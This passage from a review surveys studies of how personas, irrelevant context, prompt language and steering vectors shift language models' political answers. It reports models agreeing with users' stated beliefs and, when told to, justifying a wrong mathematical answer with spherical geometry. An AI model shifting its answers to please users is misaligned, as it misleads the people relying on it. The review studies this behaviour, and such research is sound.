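In a smaller follow-up, Bućan and colleagues wrote personas that combined an economic position with a position on government. Six of the seven models gave answers that came closer to the familiar pairings (left with libertarian, right with authoritarian) than to the other pairings. The right-authoritarian persona also moved every model's answers to the traditional side of the society axis, although the persona's text never mentioned that axis. The models seem to have added other attitudes associated with a familiar political type, although the questionnaire itself may link these attitudes.

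### Why another study found little effect

*Political Plasticity* (2026) reports that system prompts were largely ineffective at shifting models' political answers and that examples in the user's message worked better. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues wrote 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom, and compared each model's answers after left-wing and right-wing prompts. In the first experiment, the system prompt was a single line such as "Answer based on a left ideology". The second experiment added the left's or right's position on nine topics, including guns and abortion. In the third, the user's message contained four political questions with answers that were all consistent with one side.

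Most models hardly changed their answers in the first two experiments. The clearest exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the very small Gemma 2 2B. With the filled-in examples, most models' answers shifted, mainly on economic questions, and the shift grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

A further check undermines much of this result. Bianchi and colleagues reversed the questions so that "yes" now meant less freedom. Most models shifted even more than before, but in the wrong direction. Only Gemma and the two GPT-5 models continued to follow the ideology in the prompt. The researchers suspect that models had met similar questionnaires in training. Another possibility is that the examples changed how readily a model said "yes" to anything, which would look like a move towards freedom in one version and away from it in the other. (The researchers mixed "yes" and "no"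 examples at random to prevent this.)

The models that passed the check had also responded to system prompts, so there is little evidence that examples change a model's politics when a system prompt does not. The last experiment used both versions of the questions and six languages. The GPT-5 models again shifted on both axes, while most others shifted little.

That still leaves the question of why so many models ignored their system prompts. Several differences from the experiment by Bućan and colleagues could be responsible:

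- **The models.** Eight of the models in the early experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, since Gemma 2 2B moved and GPT-4.1 mostly didn't.
- **The persona.** One line gives a model less to work with than 200 words, but adding nine policy positions made little difference.
- **The surrounding text.** In the first two experiments, the user's message included four unrelated questions, such as whether to remove shoes indoors, with random answers. These may have diluted the persona.
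- **The questions.** Many had no obvious left-wing or right-wing answer. One asked whether all voluntary sports should be legal "no matter how violent", and a model told to be left-wing has little reason to change its mind about that. Bućan and colleagues wrote personas that matched the axes they measured.

The models' limits can't fully explain the result, because one of the models changed its answers substantially in another study. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open-weight models take the Political Compass Test in the role of 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. They then repeated the test with "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" added to every description. Llama 3.1 8B barely responded to the system prompts in *Political Plasticity*, but the "right-authoritarian" label moved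 it 4.5 points to the right economically and 3.7 points towards authority, on scales 20 points wide.

The label didn't always shift small models' answers in the expected direction. "Left-libertarian" moved three of the four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to the right on economics, while all three models with at least 70 billion parameters moved left. Qwen2.5 7B moved 2.8 points to the right, further than the 1.6 points it moved for "right-authoritarian". Perhaps the small models reacted to "libertarian", which in American politics suggests free markets, and gave too little weight to "left".

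### Simulated voters in Chile

Descriptions of real people allow a stricter test, because researchers can compare the model's answers with what each person chose. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) used records of 1,991 Chilean adults who had each made 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals on a civic website. Nine open-weight models chose between the same pairs when given each person's age, sex and self-reported position on a ten-point political scale.

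The models picked the same proposal as the person 51% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On each person's last two choices, the models were right 53% to 61% of the time, while a rule that picked whichever proposal had been more popular earlier in the sample was right 68% of the time.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then removed the political self-placement from the prompts of three models, and agreement with the real people rose by 2.6 to 3.7 percentage points. The models' choices had reflected this information when it was included. A classifier given Qwen3 32B's choices and basic demographics correctly identified whether a person's stated position was left or right 92.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% when it used people's own choices. Qwen's choices for the simulated Chileans were therefore much more closely tied to politics than the choices of real Chileans were.

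Qwen also seems to have misinterpreted the left–right scale. The proposals that divided its left-wing and right-wing personas tended to divide real Chileans in the opposite direction (a correlation of −0.44). The prompt had given political position only as a number out of ten. When the researchers added that 1 meant extreme left and 10 extreme right, 28% of the model's choices changed and the correlation rose to +0.41. Agreement with individuals still improved by only 4.2 points on average. The unclear prompt therefore explained some of the model's apparent failure to use context, but most of the gap remained after the scale was explained.

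Reversing the order of the two proposals changed 17% to 31% of choices across the three models, even at temperature zero. An effect of a few points from any one fact about a person is small by comparison.

In a supplementary experiment, Qwen3 8B made each person's 20 choices in sequence, with its own earlier answers in the prompt. Agreement fell from 52.9% to 49.0%. The reported accuracy figures imply that the model had started repeating itself. On the last two choices, its most common letter (A or B) made up about 80% of answers without the earlier answers in the prompt and about 99% with them. The earlier answers were the model's, not the person's, so they added no information about that person. The experiment also covered only one small model. But an ordinary chat also keeps earlier answers in the prompt, and a similar habit there would make a model look more consistent without making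 it more faithful to its persona.

The profiles contained little detail, and 87% of the people shared theirs with someone else in the sample, so no model could have reproduced every individual's choices. The lack of detail may also help explain why the simulated people varied far less than the real ones. By the researchers' measure, the models reproduced at most 6.2% of the human variation in Chile.

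### Testing many prompts at once

If labelling a scale can reverse a political pattern, a result from one prompt is weak evidence about simulated voters in general. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns that researchers choose the model, its settings and the number of calls with little guidance, and could end up with "essentially any result".

To expose this problem with a specification curve, researchers list the reasonable combinations of choices, run them all, and plot the results from lowest to highest. If nearly the whole curve lies on one side of zero, the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) gives a non-political example with anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and question, the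 effect ranged from reversed to stronger than is typical in people, so a researcher could have reported either extreme from a defensible experiment.

Political differences are more stable. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh simulated respondents to three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, an academic survey. They varied the model, persona, framing, system prompt, temperature and number of examples. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans went in the same direction in 95% of the combinations tested on two questions and 83% on the third.

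The size of the gap was less reliable. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the gap was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large among simulated respondents as among real ones. The most influential choice also depended on the topic. Framing explained 16% of the variance on gun control, compared with 6.5% for the model, but the model mattered most on the other two questions. Researchers can therefore place some trust in simulated respondents to show which party supports a policy more, but not to measure how polarised the country is.

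### Remembering a profile and using it

Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, in *Behavioral Coherence*, tested separately whether models remember a profile and whether they use it well. They wrote 627 profiles to match the makeup of a sample of American women who had had abortions. Five models then took on each profile and completed a 20-item questionnaire about abortion stigma, which covers experiences such as isolation and fear of judgment rather than opinions on abortion law.

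When asked to pick a profile's details out of a scrambled list, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. They were much less accurate in what they inferred from those details. The researchers compared each trait's association with stigma in the models' answers and in the original sample. The direction of the association matched in 321 of 530 comparisons (60.6%), where chance would give about half.

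That figure is probably too harsh, because most of the associations in the human sample were too weak to distinguish from zero. The errors repeated across models are more informative. Black women in the sample worried less about judgment than white women did, but four of the five models portrayed Black personas as more worried. Women with only a high-school education reported less isolation than women with some college education, and all five models reversed this. The models did better on religion, correctly portraying very religious women as more self-judging, though they often exaggerated the difference.

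Each mistaken answer, such as one in which a Black woman feared judgment, would look plausible by itself. The error becomes visible only when answers for many profiles are compared with data from real people. The human sample is also a limited standard, because it came from clinic patients in one period and the researchers had to guess how traits combined within each profile.

### Irrelevant context

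Models should also ignore irrelevant context. D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, tested whether they do by putting the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each Political Compass proposition. The articles were about household objects, musical genres and American presidents. The model wrote its opinion in open text, and a model judge converted it to one of the four listed options. For each paragraph, the researchers combined ten question wordings with four instructions that pressed the model to take a stance, and averaged the 40 resulting scores.

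These are some of the average shifts for a version of Llama 3.1 8B, in points. Positive numbers mean further right or more authoritarian.

| Opening paragraph | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.19 | 0.33 |
| Sink | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Gospel music | 0.58 | 1.46 |
| Jazz | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| Donald Trump | 5.25 | 3.01 |
| Barack Obama | −1.58 | −0.57 |

All six household objects moved the economic score to the right, and four of the shifts were statistically significant. Tables and bottles are unlikely to each have right-wing associations, so the common shift may come from starting with any dry encyclopedia entry. Some answers used the object in a strained analogy. One began "As a sink (or basin, for our UK friends)", which suggests that the model sometimes treated the entry as a description of itself. This would also help explain the large shift for Trump, since the model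 tended to imitate the politicians it had just read about.

These effects may differ in size in current chatbots, because D'Avenia and Basile used only small models. About 35% of the original Llama's answers had no clear stance, so they relied on a version that other developers had altered to stop it from refusing. Where the original's answers had a clear stance, the altered version's answers were on the same side 84% of the time. In Mistral 7B, the paragraphs about objects generally had little effect.

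Larger models also respond to more than the relevant parts of what they read. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) gave models progressive and conservative reading material and then asked for their views on political topics. When the researchers hid the sentences most closely related to each topic from Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the models' stated views still shifted, and the shifts were not consistently larger or smaller than before. Showing the models only those sentences produced a smaller shift than the full text did. The models may have picked up the material's general outlook and applied it to questions it barely discussed.

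### Ideology inside the model

Research on models' internal workings suggests how a general outlook could affect many answers. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that later layers use. According to the review of earlier work in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), political perspective corresponds approximately to directions, or particular patterns of change in these numbers, so activations for left-wing and right-wing text differ in a fairly regular way.

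Researchers look for a political direction in a model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a text is left-wing or right-wing. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), the best probe of a single component of Llama 3.1 8B was 90% accurate. The most informative components were mostly in the middle and later layers. There may be several political directions, and *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that learns a separate direction for each political dimension.

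A probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test that, researchers add a steering vector to the activations while the model is answering. A common recipe subtracts the average activation for one side from the average for the other:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{left}}-\bar h_{\text{right}},\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+\alpha v$$

Here $h$ is an activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If activations had only two numbers, and left-wing statements averaged (3, 1) and right-wing ones (1, 1), then $v$ would be (2, 0), and adding it would change only the first number. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* applied this push to a quarter of the relevant components in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's Political Compass scores moved towards the chosen ideology under all 11 paraphrases of the prompt. In languages other than English, the model more often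 failed to give a valid answer after the push.

This helps explain some of the prompt experiments. If a persona, a president's biography and a conservative article all push activations in the same direction, each could change answers on issues it never mentions. The same account might also explain why a right-authoritarian persona made models more traditional. Bućan and colleagues note that their results fit this account, including the weaker response to the most extreme left-wing persona, since a push beyond the range a model learned in training might have little further effect. They add that they can't identify the mechanism from their data, because they saw only the models' answers.

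The steering experiments show that artificially shifting a model's activations along a political direction can change its answers, but ordinary prompts may work in some other way. A direct test would measure how far each persona shifts the activations along that direction, then cancel the shift and check whether the answers return to the default. Finding a political direction also doesn't explain why models lean left without a persona, or show whether the model is representing its own stance, the user's, or the apparent author's.

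A single direction is also only an approximation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works poorly when the examples used to calculate the vector point in different directions, because their average represents few of them well. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that successful steering often depends more on the examples than on the model. Steering is likely to be difficult on political topics because people who agree on taxes may disagree on immigration or policing, and a vector calculated from one issue may not work for another.

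## Experiments with the language of the prompt

Translating a question replaces nearly every token but is meant to keep the meaning the same. If a model's stance depends on the language, people in different countries will get different answers and will seldom compare them. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models. Among those that received translated prompts, translation changed stances more than any other method did.

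In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from five countries in 16 languages, including English, Chinese, Arabic, Thai and Swahili. The prompts covered 14 topics, ranging from democracy and gender to public transport.

### Defining a neutral point

For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers requested ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. One of the English requests was "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies." Embedding models then converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its content. For each combination, a simple classifier learned to tell the "for" passages from the "against" passages, and it scored the neutral ones:

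$$s = 2\sigma(x\cdot\beta)-1$$

Here $x$ is the passage's embedding, $\beta$ holds the weights the classifier learned, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. A score of +1 means the passage resembles the case for the position, and −1 means it resembles the case against. The researchers put the results from three embedding models on a common scale, then used the average score of the ten neutral passages as the neutral point.

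This method needs no outside definition of the political centre, because the model supplies both poles. The drawback is that the neutral point can move even if the neutral passages don't. Suppose readers would place a model's "for" passages at 8 on a ten-point scale, its "against" passages at 2 and its neutral ones at 5. If the "against" passages are milder in another language and rate a 4, while the neutral ones still rate a 5, the neutral point falls from 0 to −0.5 on a linear scale from −1 ("against") to 1 ("for").

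Human raters checked the scores in four languages. Their average ratings for each topic correlated with the classifier's at 0.51 to 0.77. But they rated passages one language at a time, so the check supports comparisons between topics better than comparisons between languages.

### How much the language explains

| Source of variation | Share of all variance | Share of the systematic part |
|---|---|---|
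| Language, including its interaction with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, including all its interactions | 1.4% | 12% |
| Differences between prompts within a combination | 88.0% | – |

The prompt's language explains about five times as much of the variance as the choice of model, but model, language and topic together account for only 12%. The remaining 88% comes from differences among passages that share all three. Random token sampling explains little of this, since the share fell only from 87.3% to 86.8% when the researchers reran five of the models at temperature zero. They attribute the remaining variation to the wording of the prompts, although the genre, subtopic and synonyms they deliberately varied account for only 6% of it. Averages over many prompts still showed a language effect in all 11 models.

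Most of the language share is an interaction with topic, so a language moves the neutral point one way on some topics and the other way on others. Language alone explains only 1.0% of all variance. If the interaction counted towards topic instead, topic would explain about 80% of the systematic variance and language about 8%. Language would still explain more than the model on its own, but no language is consistently more conservative than another. For example, Chinese and Portuguese prompts produced neutral points 1.2 units apart on public transport, but the gap narrowed or reversed on most other topics.

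The researchers had divided the topics into value-laden and technical ones in advance, expecting language to matter more for the value-laden ones. Language explained 8.1% of the variance on the value-laden topics and 7.1% on the technical ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.267). With only 14 topics, the comparison could also miss a moderate difference. Language mattered most on democracy (11.4%) and gender (11.2%) and least on renewable energy (2.8%).

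### Uneven help for the two sides

Amayuelas and colleagues also measured even-handedness, which means giving opposing requests equally good and willing answers. A model judge used a rubric based on Anthropic's to compare 12,318 pairs of "for" and "against" passages, and marked 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. It judged that the "for" side got better help 11.5 times as often as the "against" side did.

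Only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with more than 82% on each of the other topics. All 11 models did worst on these three topics, though their overall rates ranged from 69.2% for Aya Expanse 32B to 99.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. In all 16 languages, the passages also contained more hedging in the case against than in the case for, and this gap was largest in English and German.

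The overall rate depends on the judge. On a subset of the pairs, Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% as even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2%, though they agreed on which topics were weak. Some of the climate result may also come from badly worded prompts. Two of the five templates mention only the topic, which produces requests such as "Prepare a report opposing climate change". A model could reasonably respond with a case for cutting emissions, and the judge would mark it as failing to argue the other side.

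### American and Chinese issues in two languages

*Clash of Languages* covers general topics. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) instead chose issues on which the prompt's language and the developer's country might pull a model in particular directions. They combined 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news with 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to a boss. With three framings and two languages, this gave 36,000 prompts for each of four models. A model judge classified each response's stance on the issue.

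The table gives the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of unfavourable ones, calculated from the published results:

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
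| Qwen-3 (China) | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On issues about China, every model wrote more favourably in Chinese, and three of the four went from mostly critical to mostly favourable. On issues about the United States, the Chinese models became more critical in Chinese while the American ones became slightly more favourable.

The American models' results seem to conflict with Lim and Röttger's conclusion that Chinese prompts disfavour the United States, but they may not, because a favourable text in this set isn't always pro-American. One of the issues is closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and it was among those where the American models' answers differed most between languages.

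Lim and Röttger then compared the two factors using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Changing the language produced an average divergence of 0.0663, and changing the country of origin produced 0.0559. Language had the larger effect on topics such as Xi Jinping's governance and China's response to COVID-19. Origin mattered more on some American topics, including economic policy and influence in Latin America.

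Language has a much smaller advantage here than in *Clash of Languages*. One likely reason is that Lim and Röttger grouped models by country and chose issues that divide those countries, which made an effect of origin more likely to appear. They also treat that effect as descriptive, because American and Chinese models differ in their training text, later training and legal obligations all at once.

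### Pakistani languages

*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* tested 13 models with the Political Compass Test in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. Most stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart. But GPT models moved from libertarian left in English to authoritarian left in the regional languages, and GPT-3.5 and o1-mini moved towards the authoritarian right in Urdu.

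Three native speakers of each language checked the translations, a stronger check than most of these studies use. But the researchers also adapted the statements to Pakistani culture while keeping the original quiz for English, so the questions differed as well as the language. A classifier converted the models' written opinions into quiz answers, and its errors in less widely used languages could look like political shifts.

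Models with extra training in Urdu scored closer to the centre, which the researchers interpret as less bias. But a model that understood the questions poorly could also score near the centre on this quiz.

### Refusals and omissions

A model can also withhold information in one language that it provides in another. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The non-Chinese models refused at most 2.8%. Refusals were less common in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

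Lim and Röttger's results suggest that the prompt's language matters mainly for Chinese models. On issues about China, DeepSeek-V3 refused 0.5% of requests in English and 3.7% in Chinese, and Qwen-3 refused 1.7% and 5.3%. The refusal rates of the two American models hardly changed.

Omissions are harder to detect than refusals because the user still gets an answer. Asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model described lawful management of the internet and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. Another called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the essential facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. Pan and Xu compared languages only on refusals, so it is unclear whether omissions also depend on the language.

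The differences between Chinese and other models were much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Weak technology is therefore an unlikely explanation for the larger differences on sensitive questions, and deliberate restriction is a plausible one, though Pan and Xu caution that they can't establish that regulation caused them.

### Three explanations for language effects

A model may give different answers because it learned from different text in each language, because it uses the language to guess the user's country, or because the translation changed the question. These explanations predict different results in three kinds of experiment:

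| Experiment | Different training text | Guess about the country | Changed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add political text in one language to the training | Answers shift most in that language and related ones | No particular pattern by language | No particular pattern by language |
| Keep the language and state the user's country | Little change | Answers follow the stated country | Little change |
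| Use several independent translations | Translations agree | Translations agree | Translations disagree |

Only the training-text explanation has direct experimental support. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found wording from state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training collection. Among documents mentioning particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share was as high as 24%. They then trained Llama 2 13B further on news articles scripted by the Chinese state. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

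The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. A guess about the user's country is unlikely to explain this, since people in Taiwan or Japan are not obviously likely to support Beijing. The experiment shows that training text can produce a language effect, but not how much of the effect in commercial models comes from training text.

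Waight and colleagues also had people compare GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English prompts, with the answers translated into the same language. The raters judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, so Chinese prompts don't simply make answers more positive.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, appear to contradict the training-text explanation. They compared seven open-weight models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. When asked in English which of two countries had acted more justifiably, Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral towards China before this training and favoured it by about 18 to 1 afterwards. They conclude that geopolitical bias originates in this later training.

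A model's overall preference for a country and its differences between languages can have different origins. Before the later training, switching from English to Chinese made all seven models more likely to side with China, multiplying the odds by between 1.06 and 2.2. After the later training, the switch had this effect on only five. Some of the language effect therefore seems to come from the text the models were first trained on, although one of the seven may already have had some instruction tuning.

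The evidence that models guess the user's country from the language of the prompt is indirect. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked three current models to rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −45.0 in Russian and −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The models favoured Ukraine in every language, but less strongly in the languages of countries where more people view Russia favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries).

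Models could produce this pattern by tailoring answers to the user's likely country or by having learned from local media. Poor comprehension could add to it, because a model that only partly understands a statement may rate both sides near the middle. That moves the balance towards zero, which looks like a shift towards Russia. Poor comprehension might explain the result for Sango, but probably not those for Russian or Mandarin Chinese (−42.7).

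Amayuelas and colleagues found no detectable match between neutral points and values reported in the World Values Survey on any of the 11 topics they could compare, though 16 languages are too few for a sensitive test. A more direct experiment would ask the same question in Russian for a user who says they are in Moscow and for one who says they are in Riga, then repeat both versions in Latvian. None of these studies varies language and stated country independently.

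In *Clash of Languages*, Claude Opus 4.7 translated each phrase into each language only once, and all 11 models received the same translations. The models showed similar patterns across languages, which could come from either the languages themselves or the chosen words. Swapping synonyms within a language moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language. Word choice is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the swaps changed only words such as "about" and "regarding", while each topic kept a single translated name. A slightly loaded name would produce the kind of interaction between language and topic that dominates the results. An automated audit found no serious problems with the topic names, but it can't rule out differences in connotation. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effect of language from that of wording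 requires a second, independent translation.

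## Political questions compared with neutral tasks

Language models are sensitive to prompts on many kinds of task, so a model may change its answer about immigration for reasons that have little to do with politics. Most of the experiments described so far used only political questions, so they can't show whether the weakness is political or general. Developers need to know which it is, because a model that is just as unsteady on medical questions needs a general remedy, while unsteadiness mainly on politics probably comes from the topics themselves or from how developers train models to handle them. Most researchers assume that answers to political questions are more sensitive to prompts, but few have checked. Amayuelas and colleagues found no clear difference between value-laden and technical topics when they changed the prompt's language. The other available comparisons give conflicting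 results, and none combines well-matched questions with a noise floor for each kind of question.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test makes the same changes to political and neutral questions, keeps the answer format the same, and repeats every version. Researchers can then subtract each noise floor before comparing the two kinds of question:

$$\text{difference}=(D_{\text{versions}}-D_{\text{repeats}})_{\text{political}}-(D_{\text{versions}}-D_{\text{repeats}})_{\text{neutral}}$$

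As before, $D$ is the share of answer pairs that disagree. Suppose a model answers a political question many times in two wordings, and does the same with a neutral question about which it knows little, such as whether one obscure river is longer than another:

| | Political question | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" with the first wording | 90% | 70% |
| "Yes" with the second wording | 60% | 70% |
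| Disagreement between wordings | 42% | 42% |
| Noise floor, averaged over both wordings | 33% | 42% |
| Excess over noise | 9 points | 0 points |

Raw sensitivity is 42% for both the political questions and the river questions, but the new wording affects only the political answers. The river answers vary just as much when the wording stays the same. With yes-or-no answers, the excess equals the square of the change in the share of "yes" answers, so an excess of only 9 points means that share changed by 30 points.

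It is hard to make equivalent prompt changes to political questions and neutral tasks. Synonyms and reordered options work for any question, but a loaded term like "illegal immigrant" has no obvious counterpart in arithmetic. Mentioning the user's party also has a different effect, because it suggests what the user wants to hear about taxes but not about a geometry problem. To compare loaded wording across subjects, researchers would at least need to check that it is equally strong in each. *Framing Matters* (2026) includes a suitable rubric, which human raters used to score reframed texts from 1 to 5 on how noticeable the framing was and whether it became open advocacy.

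### Election questions asked every day

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) has the largest dataset on this subject. From 23 July to 12 November 2024, the team put 573 handwritten questions to 12 models, most of them daily. Each question had 22 versions, making 12,606 prompts. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports more than 16 million answers in total. Eight of the models had no internet access. The other four were a Perplexity model with search and copies of three of the eight with Google search added.

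Eleven of the versions began with a statement of identity, such as "I am a Democrat", "I am Hispanic" or "I identify as a woman". To compare the answers, the researchers turned each one into an embedding of 384 numbers and computed the cosine distance between pairs:

$$\text{distance}=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when two embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The researchers compared only answers that the same model gave to the same question on the same day.

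Every model's answers varied with the user's identity, by about 0.08 on average. Cen and colleagues used 16 questions about election procedure, such as when the election would be held and who could vote, as a baseline. For most models, answers varied more on questions about the candidates and the election's consequences than on the baseline questions, and for several they also varied more on recent events. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive model, and GPT-4 was usually the least. GPT-4o's answers changed most in response to the user's party and least in response to "I am White", while Gemini's showed almost the opposite pattern.

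These distances don't measure stance. When asked about the healthcare debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a self-described Democrat a list that began with universal coverage, while a Republican got an account that began with Republican priorities, then covered health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits. Cen and colleagues point out that the answers had similar content but differed in order, emphasis and wording, which is arguably acceptable tailoring.

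The procedural questions used as a baseline are a poor match for the other questions. "When is the 2024 US presidential election?" has one short correct answer, whereas a question about how people will remember the election can be answered with many different essays. A question about how people will remember a film might produce just as much variation. Some of the procedural questions are also politically contested in the United States, including those on voter ID and fraud prevention. The researchers included 32 questions unrelated to elections, on arithmetic, general knowledge and medicine, but asked them without identity statements because they were meant to detect general updates to the models.

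Another problem is that answers to identical prompts fluctuated from day to day, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero. Gemini 1.0 Pro, the model most sensitive to identity, fluctuated more than some others. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that such fluctuations are consistent with some of the measured sensitivity, but they did not subtract them. Someone could do so with their public dataset by comparing each prompt's answers on neighbouring days. That analysis would have to avoid dates such as 3 September, when answers from several Claude and GPT models changed abruptly for no known reason.

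The same study found that models gave inconsistent answers to related questions. The researchers asked models to predict exit polls for all voters and, separately, for each candidate's voters. If a model predicts that 30% of Harris voters and 20% of Trump voters will say that life will get better, an overall figure of 24% implies that 40% of voters chose Harris. GPT-4o's predictions implied that the electorate resembled Trump voters on some questions, such as how well the federal government works, and Harris voters on others, such as climate change. On one question, its overall figure was lower than its figure for any candidate's voters, which is impossible for an average of those groups. Without a similar task on a neutral subject, it is unclear whether these inconsistencies come from the political subject or from poor arithmetic.

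### The same cues for opinions and facts

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, came closer to a matched test by using the same cues in prompts about opinions and prompts about facts. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics and ran each one ten times on each of six models. Every prompt stated a belief, such as that abortion is totally justified or that gravity makes objects fall, and ended with a yes-or-no question. Half the prompts also told the model to focus on evidence that supported or challenged the user's view.

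Each belief appeared alongside its opposite. A model that always took the same side of an issue would therefore match the cue 50% of the time, and anything above that suggests influence. These are the results for seven of the topics:

| Topic | Answers that followed the instruction | Answers that agreed with the stated belief (no instruction) |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of speech | 80.6% | 56.1% |
| Abortion | 78.5% | 50.8% |
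| LGBT rights | 63.1% | 56.4% |
| Cause of climate change | 62.7% | 54.0% |
| Mathematics | 75.0% | 49.0% |
| Physics | 68.0% | 48.1% |
| Biology | 62.9% | 51.9% |

Adas and colleagues conclude from the first column that facts are less susceptible than opinions, though far from immune. The gap is small, with the three factual topics averaging 68.6% and the five they class as opinion (the four political ones here and a question about the greatest philosopher) averaging 72.0%. Answers on mathematics moved more than those on LGBT rights. Classing the main cause of climate change as opinion is also debatable, since it is a factual matter.

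The instruction may also have changed the task, since a model told to concentrate on evidence against a view could reasonably read the whole prompt as a request to argue a side. This half of the experiment therefore mostly measures how readily models follow instructions. If models always gave the right answer when the instruction favoured it, the 75% figure for mathematics means that they gave the wrong answer half the time when the instruction favoured the wrong answer. Some models justified the wrong answer with spherical geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180 degrees.

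The prompts without an instruction are more informative. On these prompts, agreement with the user was significantly above 50% for freedom of speech, LGBT rights, climate change and whether the Second World War was justified, but not for any of the three factual topics. We would expect this if political answers were more sensitive to the user's opinion than factual answers.

This result is weak evidence, however. The tests treated up to 480 answers per topic as independent, although they came from only eight prompts and six models. The tests could also detect only agreement above 50%, so the 42.7% agreement about the French Revolution could not count as significant, even though it was further from 50% than agreement on any topic with a significant effect.

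The published biology results include 60 fewer answers for the false belief about DNA than for the true one, and weighting the two beliefs equally lowers agreement from 51.9% to 45.4%. The models or the scoring probably mishandled negated questions, since a bare "no" to "Does DNA not carry genetic information?" can mean two opposite things. This is more likely than models deliberately contradicting users about genetics. Such errors are as large as most of the political effects.

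### Earlier comparisons of contested and settled questions

Two older studies compared more topics, using models that developers have since replaced. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions, including translations, on controversial topics such as euthanasia and uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. They measured how much a model's answers varied across paraphrases, related questions, answer formats and four languages. The score is 0 when the answers are identical and about 0.46 when a model switches completely between two options.

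Moore and colleagues found that models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones in every comparison they made between the two. Across related questions, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probabilities of the options directly, so random sampling didn't inflate these figures.

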